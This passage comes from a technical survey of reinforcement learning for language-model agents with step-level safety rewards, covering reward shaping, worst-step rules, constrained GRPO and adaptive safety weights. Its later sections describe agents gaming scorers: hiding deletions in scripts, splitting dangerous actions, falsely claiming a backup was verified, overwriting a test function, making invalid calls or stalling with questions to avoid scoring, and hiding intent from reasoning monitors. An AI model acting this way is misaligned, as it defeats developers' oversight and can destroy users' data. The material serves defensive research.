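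Penalising the rises gives the same result. From step 4 onwards, the rises sum to C − V_4, provided C replaces the estimate after the last step, so the averages are again 0.40 and −0.20.

A developer who penalizes both C at the end and the rises along the way gets 0.80 and −0.40. The harmful episode receives a total penalty of 1.98 for one deletion. With accurate estimates, this has the same average effect as doubling η. A developer who compares this run with one that used C alone may credit the dense signal for an improvement that came from the heavier penalty. Setting the estimate to zero after the last step, as the shaping theorem requires, removes the duplicate penalty. The fall from 1.00 to 0 at step 6 then cancels the label, and the total returns to 0.98.

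A larger error is to use a cumulative score as a one-step reward. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) notes that its process rewards are Q-values, which predict all the reward still to come. PPO adds up the rewards that follow each step. If those rewards are danger levels, the total penalty for skipping the check in the harmful episode is 0.60 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.60. *AgentRM* (2025) defines a step's reward as the difference between successive Q-values, which prevents this error.

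Subtracting the estimate twice causes a different problem. At step 5, the remaining rises sum to 0.40. If the developer subtracts the danger estimate of 0.60 again as a baseline, the cost advantage is −0.20, so the deletion receives credit. Because the extra subtraction is the same for every action at that prefix, its effect cancels on average, but only after many more episodes. A critic for a shaped reward should be trained on that shaped reward. When the estimates are accurate, it should predict zero everywhere, because future rises and falls balance on average.

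### PURE and the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained mathematics models on scores for each reasoning step and attributed a failure of this approach to summing the scores. In one example, an answer had three planning steps, which scored well, followed by six calculation steps, some of which were wrong and scored badly. Summing the later scores made planning more likely and the incorrect steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Sums also grow with the number of steps, which makes the values harder to keep stable.

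Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If r_t is the score of step t and w is the worst step, the return is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform each score and then sum as usual:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(−r_j/τ)

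With a small τ (they used 0.1), nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score.

When step scores were summed, a 7-billion-parameter model's training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 its average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the same reward model but the minimum rule, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved version averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on correct final answers alone, and the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

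Around update 270, the model trained only on step scores began to exploit them, and its accuracy fell sharply. Supplying the true answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one small competition, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 45.4 for step scores, 45.3 for final answers and 46.0 for the combination. The evidence is therefore much stronger for stability than for better final accuracy.

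The experiment summed raw scores, so it does not show that summing changes in a score would fail. PURE's objection that sums grow with the number of steps does not apply to changes in the danger score, because they always add up to C − V_1, however many steps there are.

### From a wrong calculation to a harmful action

The case for a worst-step rule applies to safety in one respect, because a single deletion can make a whole episode unsafe, just as a single bad step can ruin a proof. Using the highest unsafe score would preserve the deletion's effect, which averaging over many careful steps would dilute.

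The rule suits verdicts better than danger estimates. After a deletion the danger estimate stays at 1.00, so the deletion in step 5 and the final report in step 6 tie for the worst. PURE's formula, applied to danger with the signs reversed, would then penalize each of them by about 0.50. A verdict model could instead score the deletion high and an honest report low.

Even with good verdicts, the rule leaves several problems:

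- In the disk-space episode, steps 1 to 5 all get the same return, much like GRPO's uniform blame.
- A second deletion costs nothing extra if it is no worse than the first, and restoring the data earns nothing.
- Harm that builds up from several routine steps, such as moving a confidential file and later sharing the folder, may have no single step with a high score.
- False alarms accumulate. If a scorer wrongly flags 6% of safe steps, roughly StepGuard's rate on one benchmark, and its errors are independent, it flags at least one step in 31% of harmless six-step episodes and 95% of harmless 50-step episodes.

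Averaging several of the worst scores reduces the effect of isolated scoring errors. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm in a learned video simulator, where a safety head predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each control step. It scores each episode by the mean of its 16 highest probabilities. This works for a robot because a collision can last for many control steps. But if a text agent made one unsafe deletion, scored 1, and took 49 safe steps, each scored 0, the episode would score only 1/16, or about 0.06.

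### One summed reward or separate advantages

The agent must also complete its task, so the developer has to combine the task reward with the safety cost. The developer can subtract the safety penalty from the task reward and normalise the result, or normalise the reward and cost separately and then combine them using the safety weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods give different updates in GRPO.

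As an example, eight episodes of one task each have a reward R, which is 1 for finishing, and a harm label C. One episode finishes but causes harm, three finish safely and four fail safely. The summed version computes S = R − ηC for each episode, then subtracts the group's mean S and divides by its standard deviation, σ_S. The separate version normalises R and C individually, then subtracts η times the normalised C from the normalised R. The table lists the advantages.

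| Episode | Summed, η = 1 | Summed, η = 4 | Separate, η = 1 | Separate, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes with harm (1) | −0.77 | −2.45 | −1.65 | −9.58 |
| Finishes safely (3) | +1.29 | +0.82 | +1.38 | +2.51 |
| Fails safely (4) | −0.77 | 0.00 | −0.62 | +0.51 |

With the summed reward and η = 1, finishing with harm scores the same as failing safely. Raising η to 4 separates them, but it also shrinks the gap in advantage between finishing safely and failing from 2.07 to 0.82, even though the task reward is unchanged. In the separate version, the gap stays at 2.00.

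This happens because the task and harm weights share a denominator, σ_S. Girgis and colleagues prove that summing first is equivalent to weighting the normalised task reward by σ_R/σ_S and the normalised harm by ησ_C/σ_S. In the example, σ_R is 0.50 and σ_C is 0.33, and σ_S grows from 0.48 to 1.22 as η goes from 1 to 4. The effective harm weight therefore rises only from 0.68 to 1.08, while the effective task weight falls from 1.03 to 0.41.

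Their experiments mostly favour separate advantages. On a driving benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model had to meet three safety rules in 99% of scenes. On real scenes, the model trained with separate advantages kept the car within the drivable area 92.8% of the time, against 88.7% with summed rewards. It avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time, against 95.5% with summed rewards. Neither version reached 99% on either rule. In a mathematics test that rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of questions correctly with separate advantages and 73.1% with summed rewards.

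The distortion can also make an agent more cautious than intended. In a gridworld with lava, summing the rewards cut the rate of stepping on lava almost to zero, even when the assigned weight was tiny, but the agent also reached its goal less often. A developer concerned only with harm might prefer that result but could not have predicted it from the assigned weight.

Separate normalisation has its own drawback when harm is rare, because it divides by σ_C. The difference in normalised cost between a harmful and a harmless episode is 4.1 if one of 16 episodes is harmful and 2.0 if eight are, so each harmful episode counts for less on the riskiest tasks. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not exactly preserve the original objective. With learned step scores, dividing by the small standard deviation of a harmless group also magnifies the scorer's errors. When harm is rare,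 it is probably better to keep the two advantages separate but divide the cost by a fixed scale estimated over many batches.

### Adjusting the safety weight to a harm limit

Instead of choosing η by hand, the developer can set a limit d on the share of episodes that end in harm. The aim is then to maximise task reward while keeping the harm rate at or below d. The Lagrangian method combines these in one expression,

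expected task reward − η(harm rate − d)

and alternates between improving the policy and updating the weight:

η ← max(0, η + α(observed harm rate − d))

Here α sets how fast the weight adjusts. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. Girgis and colleagues also rescale the task-reward and constraint weights to sum to 1, so that a badly violated constraint can dominate the update without making it very large.

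The adjustment becomes slow and noisy when harm is rare. Suppose the limit d is 0.001, the true rate is 0.002 and α is 0.1. On average η rises by 0.0001 per update, so it needs 10,000 updates to rise by 1. With 128 episodes per batch, 77% of batches contain no harm. Each of those batches lowers η even though the agent is causing twice the permitted harm. Dividing the gap by d would raise η by 0.1 per update on average, and pooling the harm rate over many batches would reduce the noise.

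*SafeDojo* updates its weight η from predicted costs instead of observed ones. This provides a signal in every batch, but if the scorer underestimates danger, η would fall when it should rise. At the chosen point in training, the average predicted cost was 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, but the paper warns that this does not establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint. Observed harm labels are a safer basis for updating η, even when step scores are used to update the policy.

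The initial weight η still matters. On one *SafeDojo* task, 38% of runs succeeded without a collision when η started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With α = 0.05 and a gap of 0.1 between cost and limit, each update changes η by 0.005, so a poor initial value would persist for much of training.

### A language-model example with question budgets

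*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The model received programming problems with missing or contradictory details and could ask a simulated user questions before submitting code. The constraints limited the average number of questions and the average number of turns, so the study tests the method but not whether it prevents harm.

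Three value heads predict the future task reward, question cost and turn cost. Each produces its own stream of advantages with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The algorithm normalises the streams across the batch and combines them:

A = A_reward − η_1 · A_questions − η_2 · A_turns

Before each policy update, η_1 moves by 0.1 times the gap between the average number of questions and the limit, and stays between 0 and 10. A cost value head for harm could replace the question head without other changes to the structure.

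The untrained model asked 0.86 questions per problem and passed 69.0% of the tests. With a limit of 0.75, the models from two training runs asked 0.78 and 0.72 questions and passed 7.1 and 5.8 percentage points more tests. With a limit of 0.5, the better-documented result is the saving, about 0.45 questions per problem, with no significant change in tests passed. Ordinary PPO training explains part of the improvement, since accuracy also rose in runs with a limit so loose that η_1 stayed near zero.

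The turn weight η_2 stayed at 0 throughout because the limit was 4 turns and no batch averaged more than 3.33. If a developer set a harm limit above the agent's current rate of harm, the corresponding weight η could also fall to zero, and training would stop discouraging harm. In the lava gridworld, violations rose towards the permitted rate as the weights adapted. A positive minimum for η would keep some penalty on harm.

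Meeting a limit in validation also did not guarantee meeting it in testing. The model trained with a limit of 0.25 questions per problem asked exactly 0.25 on 52 validation problems but 0.42 on 417 test problems. Questions are common enough for this gap to be visible, but a similar gap in the rate of a rare harm could go unnoticed.

Rajput and Vogelstein normalise the combined advantage a second time. If the streams are independent, this divides every term by √(1 + η_1² + η_2²), so at η_1 = 3 the task advantage shrinks to about a third. Task and cost keep their intended ratio, but a heavier penalty again slows task learning.

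### Tokens, tool output and clipping

A step score has to reach the tokens the agent wrote. PURE places it on the last token of the step, and the return passes it back to the earlier tokens. This needs γ = 1 and λ = 1 within the step, since with λ = 0.95 per token, a token 100 places earlier would receive only 0.6% of the score. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every token in the step the same credit, without dividing by the step's length. This matches a step-level update, because the log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It also leaves the credit uncentred, so a step that changes nothing gets exactly zero.

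Dividing by the number of steps can introduce a bias. When Cheng and colleagues used an average score per step as the baseline, the baseline penalised answers with more steps, and the model eventually wrote each answer as one very long step. An agent could similarly pack several commands into a single tool call.

The update should exclude tool output but include every token that expresses a choice. Rajput and Vogelstein exclude the short prefix that marks a turn as a question or an answer, so training influences the decision to ask only indirectly, through weights shared with the rest of the text. In a server agent, excluding the name of the chosen tool would weaken the penalty on the tokens that select deletion.

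Chen and colleagues, who reward changes in task progress, limit each change to 0.3 in most of their runs. They note that the limited changes no longer sum to the final progress, and do not claim that the best policy stays the same. With danger estimates, a limit of 0.3 would reduce the total for the harmful disk-space episode from 0.98 to 0.78. If the agent skipped the check but got lucky, the total would rise from −0.02 to 0.18, so the gap between harm and no harm would shrink from 1.00 to 0.60. Changes in a probability already lie between −1 and 1, so limiting them further brings little benefit. PPO's separate limit on policy changes can stay.

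### Keeping the final harm label

Step scores should supplement the harm label, because only the label records what happened. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent 1 point for passing a long task and adds 0.25 times its final progress, measured from 0 to 1, so any passing episode scores above any failing one. Similarly, any harmful episode would be penalised more than any harmless one if C had a weight of 1 and the step penalties could never total more than 0.25. Penalising danger levels would break this ordering, because at a constant level of 0.03 and a weight of 0.25, a harmless episode's total penalty would exceed that of a harm label after 134 steps.

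Hu and colleagues compute progress after every turn, but they add the changes into one number per episode. GRPO can therefore rank failed episodes, but it still treats all the steps within each one alike. To use step scores to assign blame to particular steps, the developer has to keep the scores separate until each step's advantage has been computed.

Song and colleagues tested their turn rewards separately from a final check, in which a judge looks for serious safety violations in each finished conversation. If the judge finds one, a fixed penalty replaces the advantages of the whole episode. Adding turn rewards to the baseline reduced violations only from 7.6% to 7.1%, while adding the final check reduced them to 2.8%. The turn rewards measured distress and resistance, not the violations themselves, so better-targeted scores might have done more. The final check also lowered the quality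 of care from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method reached 0.82 with 2.1% violations.

That penalty is still the same for every turn. A developer with a danger estimate could instead give half the weight to C − V_t and half to the estimate's rise over the step. The weights sum to 1, so the danger counts only once. The penalty for skipping the backup check would then be 0.60 when harm follows and 0.10 when it doesn't, an average of 0.40.

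## How the agent in training can exploit or outgrow its scorer

Even careful tests before training measure a scorer on steps that an earlier agent took. Training then pushes the agent towards better scores, and so towards any dangerous action that the scorer wrongly rates as safe. The scorer's accuracy can collapse even if the scorer stays the same, because the agent now takes different steps.

### Why optimisation finds the scorer's mistakes

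Suppose an agent has three ways to free disk space. Archiving old logs is safe but slow, and it finishes within the turn limit half the time, so its average task reward is 0.5. An unsafe deletion always works and earns 1, but the scorer recognises it and subtracts 1, leaving 0. If the agent hides the same deletion inside a script, the scorer rates it as safe and the agent keeps the full reward of 1. At first the agent hides the deletion in 0.1% of cases, so the scorer is 99.9% accurate on the collected steps.

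The table uses the same penalty for leaving the starting policy as the progress advantage, so under the best policy each action's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

| Optimisation | Archives logs | Deletes openly | Deletes by script | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| β = 0.2 | 97.8% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
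| β = 0.1 | 85.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| β = 0.05 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Light optimisation makes the agent much safer, but stronger optimisation makes it more dangerous than it was at the start. Meanwhile, the scorer flags fewer and fewer steps, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement. The share of unsafe steps it catches falls from 99% to 40% at β = 0.2 and to less than 1% at β = 0.1.

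Process reward models for mathematics have failed in this way. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained on competition problems earned step rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Rewording a correct solution rarely misled the scorers, but they often missed logical errors that the researchers had inserted. PURE, Cheng and colleagues' worst-step method, delayed such exploitation but did not prevent it.

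### How a dangerous step can pass as a safe one

An agent can split a dangerous action into several harmless-looking calls. It might write a script, make it executable and run it, so that no single call contains a deletion command. Splitting helps the agent most when the developer penalises only scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, an action that would score 0.60 goes unpenalised if the agent splits it into six that score 0.10 each. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), a post from the coding-software company Cursor, mentions a similar trick, in which a model splits its code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score.

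The agent can also change what it writes about an action. If it claims "backup verified" before deleting the data but never ran the check, a scorer that treats the claim as evidence will lower its danger estimate. A scorer should therefore look for the check's output in the prefix and give the agent's claims little weight.

Keeping the harm label offers some protection against both tricks. Signed changes in a danger estimate add up to the same total even if the intermediate estimates are wrong, so a false claim only delays the penalty until the label arrives. Verdicts are not corrected this way. Neither method helps if the agent schedules the deletion for after the episode ends, because C is then also 0.

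### A benchmark of penalties and screening

In December 2025, researchers published a benchmark of ways to stop reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. The training code checked each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), which the model could replace with its own version. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 updates and by the end of training hacked in about 79% of test answers.

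The researchers used a monitor to flag hacks and compared two ways of handling flagged answers. One was a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. The other was screening, which removed the flagged answer from the update. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Hacking with a penalty | Hacking with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
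| Linear probe on the model's internal states | About 80% with a penalty | 0% | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | About 50% | No run above 20% | Two of three runs learned to hack |

The perfect monitor also led to better programming than training without the loophole. To simulate a weaker monitor, the researchers flipped some of its labels at random. At 90% accuracy with a penalty, one of three runs learned to hack and the average hacking rate was 15%, which was worse than the result with the less accurate probe. Overall accuracy was a poor guide because it doesn't distinguish missed hacks from false alarms. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so its penalty still suppressed them. The model learned less about programming because of the judge's many false alarms.

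Monitor accuracy correlated strongly with programming performance, at 0.75 under penalties and 0.83 under screening. At equal accuracy, screening preserved 2.3 percentage points more performance than penalties. However, four screening runs ended with hacking above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

That one penalty run shows how large a penalty must be. A correct-looking answer earned 3 points, and the penalty was also 3. With 10% of hacks escaping, the average gain from hacking was 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so hacking still earned more than an honest wrong answer. If a hack earns g and the monitor catches a share q of hacks, the penalty must exceed g/q to make the average gain negative. Here that threshold is 3.33, and it rises to 6 if q falls to 0.5. A larger penalty also punishes every false alarm more heavily, so raising it cannot fully replace a better scorer.

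Screening failed for a different reason. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the answers, and the few hacks it missed dominated the update because the remaining batch was so small.

In the runs that learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while in the others it barely fell or rose. There were too few runs to prove that the models had learned to evade the monitor, but one screening run hints that they may have. The model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens as hacking spread, and the judge was less accurate on long answers.

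The results for the probe and the judge are the most relevant to learned safety scores, because both make systematic mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Randomly flipped labels have no such pattern, so they probably understate the danger of a learned scorer with the same accuracy. The penalty arithmetic also applies to harm, with g as whatever the agent gains from the unsafe shortcut. But the monitors judged complete answers, and GRPO spread each penalty over the whole answer, so the benchmark does not test step-level credit. Hacking was also common once the model had found it, whereas a harm that stays at 1 in 1,000 would give a monitor far fewer cases to catch.

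### Scoring the agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a scorer could use this text because an agent that plans to skip a check may say so. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that a language model reading an agent's reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training reward helped when optimisation was light. Under heavier optimisation, agents learned to hide their intent and continued to misbehave.

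Google found the same effect by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, where a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

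If the 26% rise and the two shares refer to the same hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The large drop in hacking-related words would therefore have been a very misleading measure of the model's behaviour.

Scoring only actions and their effects avoids directly rewarding the agent for hiding its reasoning. In the disk-space example, an agent might write "no time to check the backup" and then delete the data. If the scorer penalizes that sentence, the agent can learn to leave it out and still delete the data. Scoring the action penalizes the unchecked deletion regardless of what the agent writes. The state of the sandbox afterwards is even harder to disguise than the action.

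*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalising only a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. In a follow-up experiment on multiple-choice questions with leaked answers, small Qwen models penalised only on their final summaries also learned to hide their use of the leaks, and some continued to do so on tasks absent from training. Those tasks could be cheated without any reasoning, and the clearest cases came from selected runs, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

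To limit the second kind of leak, a developer can apply the safety advantage only to the tokens of the tool call and not to the reasoning before it. A bad plan is then not penalised directly, but the tradeoff is probably worthwhile because a monitor that doesn't affect the reward can still use the unpenalised reasoning to detect problems.

### Steps that receive no score

An agent can also avoid a scorer by producing steps that never reach it. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users, and at first it discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

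Training can make broken calls more likely even when it discards the attempts that contain them. Suppose the algorithm uses the average reward over all tasks, 0.5, as its baseline, and valid attempts at one hard task succeed 10% of the time. Those attempts have an average advantage of −0.4, so training makes them less likely, and some of the lost probability shifts to broken calls. Comparing each attempt only with other valid attempts at the same task would remove this pressure on average.

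A safety scorer may fail to assess a step because the command exceeds its input limit, the script is in a file it does not open, or it times out. If the training code records a missing score as 0, it treats the step as perfectly safe. It is better to hold back the episode until the step has a score, or to assign a cautious default score. A broken call that never ran did no harm, so its danger score should be 0, but the agent should still lose task reward for it.

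Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing, so the rate of edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. Step-level safety penalties create the same incentive. Asking before gaining write access at step 3 may be sensible, but asking before listing disk usage only helps the agent avoid being scored.

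### When the harmful examples run out

The scorer can also fail because successful training makes harmful episodes rare. In a batch of 512 episodes, a harm rate of 5% gives about 26 harmful episodes on average. At 0.1%, the average is about 0.5, and about 60% of batches contain none. A cost value head that learns from the ten latest batches would then have about five harmful episodes to learn from, down from about 256.

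With so few examples, the head can lower its loss by predicting almost no danger anywhere. It may gradually lose the ability to recognize dangerous prefixes, leaving little to stop the agent from drifting back to its earlier harmful behavior. The harm rate must rise again before the head can relearn. This cycle follows from the arithmetic and is not an experimental finding.

The few harmful episodes that remain are also unrepresentative of those seen before training. In the earlier example, scripted deletions rose from 1% of unsafe steps before training to 60% at β = 0.2, because training had removed most of the unsafe steps that the scorer recognised. Scripted deletions are the steps most worth labelling, but they are also the hardest to find with the current scorer.

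An outdated forecaster can also overestimate danger. Once the agent always checks for a backup, the forecaster still raises its danger estimate by 0.17 when the agent gains write access, so the agent learns to avoid an action that has become safe.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy for a shortage of harmful episodes is to store past ones and mix them into each of the scorer's training batches. This works well for a scorer that judges each action, because the label depends only on the action and the steps before it. For a scorer that predicts later harm, the stored episodes show what an earlier agent did next, so the developer should restart the current agent from the stored steps, which requires a sandbox that can restore them. Adding stored episodes also makes harm more common in the batch than it is in practice. If the natural harm rate is 0.1%, adding 26 harmful episodes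 to a batch raises their share to about 5%, and the developer has to correct the scores for the difference.

Stored episodes contain only known kinds of harm. To find new kinds, annotators have to label recent steps periodically, especially those that the scorer rates as safe. In the example, to have a 95% chance of finding a scripted deletion, they would need to label about 2,700 such steps before training, but only about 220 at β = 0.2. The number falls because optimisation makes the scorer's mistakes more common, so annotators have to check before those mistakes dominate the agent's behaviour.

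The developer can then retrain the scorer on the new labels. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, a method that updates the policy and the reward model together to avoid relying on a fixed scorer. But each update to the scorer changes what a given score means, so scores from different points in training are not directly comparable. The developer should rescore a fixed set of labelled steps after every update to separate changes in the agent from changes in the scorer.

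Using several scorers and taking the highest danger score makes each blind spot harder to exploit. If three scorers each miss 10% of unsafe steps independently, only 0.1% of unsafe steps get past all three, but if they were trained on the same labels and share a blind spot, they still miss 10%. Running three scorers also triples the compute and raises more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 6% of safe steps independently, together they flag about 17%.

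A held-out judge helps only if its scores are never part of the reward. The developer should train it on different data and, where possible, base its scores on the sandbox's actual state instead of the agent's text. The judge uses compute and labels that the developer could otherwise use for training. Choosing among many saved versions of the agent by the judge's scores also mildly optimises the agent for those scores, so the developer should do this sparingly and keep a separate test for the final version.

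### Warning signs during training

Average reward is a poor way to detect exploitation because successful exploitation raises it. Microsoft (2026) describes a related problem in tool-using agents, where instability builds up after unfamiliar tool results but may not show up in overall measures of reward, randomness and distance from the starting policy. Developers should therefore break their logs down by tool and task type.

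Changes in ordinary behaviour can reveal an exploit that nobody has labelled. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall used a hand-designed reward at each step to train a tiny controller that directed a code-writing model. The controller solved none of the held-out problems in any of five runs. It spent 31% of its actions running tests, compared with 8% for a controller trained on a reward that penalised actions, and its episodes averaged 14.5 steps, compared with 5.2.

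| What to log | Warning sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scorer and independent labels | It falls while scores improve | The benchmark's hacking runs lost about 16 points of monitor accuracy |
| Answer and episode length | Sudden growth | The benchmark's judge, and Wheeler and Lofwall's controller |
| Unscored and invalid calls | They become more common on hard tasks | Jackson and colleagues |
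| Questions and edits | Questions replace work | Jackson and colleagues |
| Misbehaviour missing from the reasoning | Its share rises | Google |
| Harmful episodes in the scorer's recent data | Too few to learn from | Inferred from the harm rate |

These signs show that behaviour has changed, but often not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help a developer tell whether the safety score or the task reward is spreading an evasive habit.

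If the scorer and the held-out judge begin to disagree, the developer should pause policy updates and have people label the disputed steps. If the scorer was wrong, the developer should retrain it on those steps and restart the agent from a version saved before the disagreement began. Without the restart, the agent keeps the habit it has learned, and training with the retrained scorer has to remove it.

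## Results of training with step-level safety signals

Few studies have trained a language model's own weights on a safety signal finer than one safe-or-unsafe verdict per episode. SafeSearch comes closest to a step-level reward by scoring every search query an agent writes. Other methods add up a penalty over the course of a single answer, or judge whole episodes in more detail.

### SafeSearch scores each query

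In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. An agent can search up to three times before it answers, so an episode has at most four steps. Searching made the models less safe to begin with. Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% of StrongReject requests without search, 27.3% as a search agent, and 36.3% after further training to answer questions correctly.

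The main experiments used PPO on a mixture of 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 adversarial prompts. An ordinary question earned 1 point for a correct answer. For the adversarial prompts, a second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged the final answer and every query:

reward = 0.5 × [answer score + 0.01 × (sum of query scores)]

An unsafe answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores +1 to +4 depending on how helpful it is. The first query scores +1 if safe and −3.5 if unsafe, and each later query counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The model receives each query's score at the last token of that query, and the answer's score at the end of the episode.

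These weights make the query scores tiny. Three unsafe queries lower the reward by 0.047 in total, while giving an unsafe answer instead of the least helpful safe one lowers it by 1.25, so no set of queries could make a harmful answer worthwhile.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter agent on three sets of harmful requests: the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, StrongReject and WildTeaming, in that order. In the runs without helpfulness scores, every safe answer earned 4.

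| Reward used in training | Harmful answers, % | Episodes with a search, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 72.8 / 68.6 / 62.5 |
| Full reward | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 21.8 / 4.9 / 8.5 |
| No query scores | 8.9 / 5.8 / 3.6 | 41.9 / 27.9 / 31.5 |
| No helpfulness scores | 2.6 / 1.6 / 1.9 | 31.9 / 19.9 / 12.5 |
| Neither | 3.0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 15.3 / 1.4 / 1.9 |

The most direct published test of a step-level safety reward compares the full reward with the run that had no query scores. Adding query scores cut the average rate of harmful answers from 6.1% to 1.4% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. But in the runs without helpfulness scores, adding query scores raised the average from 1.2% to 2.0%. Zhan and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded only for safe answers learns to refuse and stop searching, and that rewarding safe queries makes it search more,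 which leads to some harmful answers.

The query scores reduced searching in the first comparison and increased it in the second, and the harm rate moved in the same direction as the amount of searching in five of the six cases. The agent may therefore have learned more about when to search than about how to write a safe query.

Another result casts doubt on unsafe queries as the main cause of harm. When Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe queries from the agent trained on correct answers, its harm rates fell only to 30.5%, 31.1% and 84.7%. If unsafe queries had caused most of the harm, blocking them should have removed most of it.

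The comparison also changes two things at once, because the query scores both add extra judgements and place them at particular steps. Adding the same scores to the final reward instead would show how much the placement matters. A GRPO version of SafeSearch comes close to this test, because ordinary GRPO combines all of an episode's rewards into one total before computing advantages. Its harm rates were 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.6%, lower than the PPO version's on two of the three sets. But without a GRPO run that omits the query scores, their contribution to these rates is unknown.

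GPT-OSS-20B supplied both the training rewards and the test verdicts, so part of the improvement may reflect that judge's standards. The setting is also much easier than the disk-space task because training includes many harmful requests, searches cannot destroy anything, and every query is within three steps of the final verdict.

### A penalty that builds up along one answer

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, trained chat models with Causal GRPO, a method that works on single responses rather than agent episodes. It addresses a common attack that forces the model's answer to begin with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is". On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a linear probe of the model's internal state identified harmful requests with over 98% accuracy at the end of the request, but its accuracy fell to about chance once the forced phrase began.

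They first trained a small network to recognise the intent of a request from the model's internal state, whatever wording followed. During GRPO training, this probe compares the state at each token with the state for the original harmful request. The penalty at token t is

h_t = max(0, similarity − τ)

and the reward for the whole response is

R = general quality − α · (sum of all h_t)

The best settings were τ = 0.2 and α = 0.9. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 while the model writes harmful text and falls below 0.2 once it refuses. A response that refuses after 10 harmful tokens loses 0.9 × 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 3.6 points, and one with 200 harmful tokens loses 72.

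The probe computes a dense penalty, but GRPO then turns the sum into a single advantage shared by every token in the response. In a group with only the two responses above and equal quality scores, the advantages would be +1 and −1, the same as with a safe-or-unsafe label. In larger groups, the sum ranks responses more finely than the label would, because a response that stops early scores higher than one that stops late. It also ranks a short harmful answer above a long one, even if the short one reveals just as much.

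The starting text probably matters as much as the sum. Zhou and colleagues start each group of responses from the same dangerous text, such as a compliant phrase or a half-written harmful answer. The model therefore continues or refuses from the same point in every response, and it produces harmful responses often enough to compare them with safe ones. Restarting an agent from saved dangerous prefixes would have the same two advantages.

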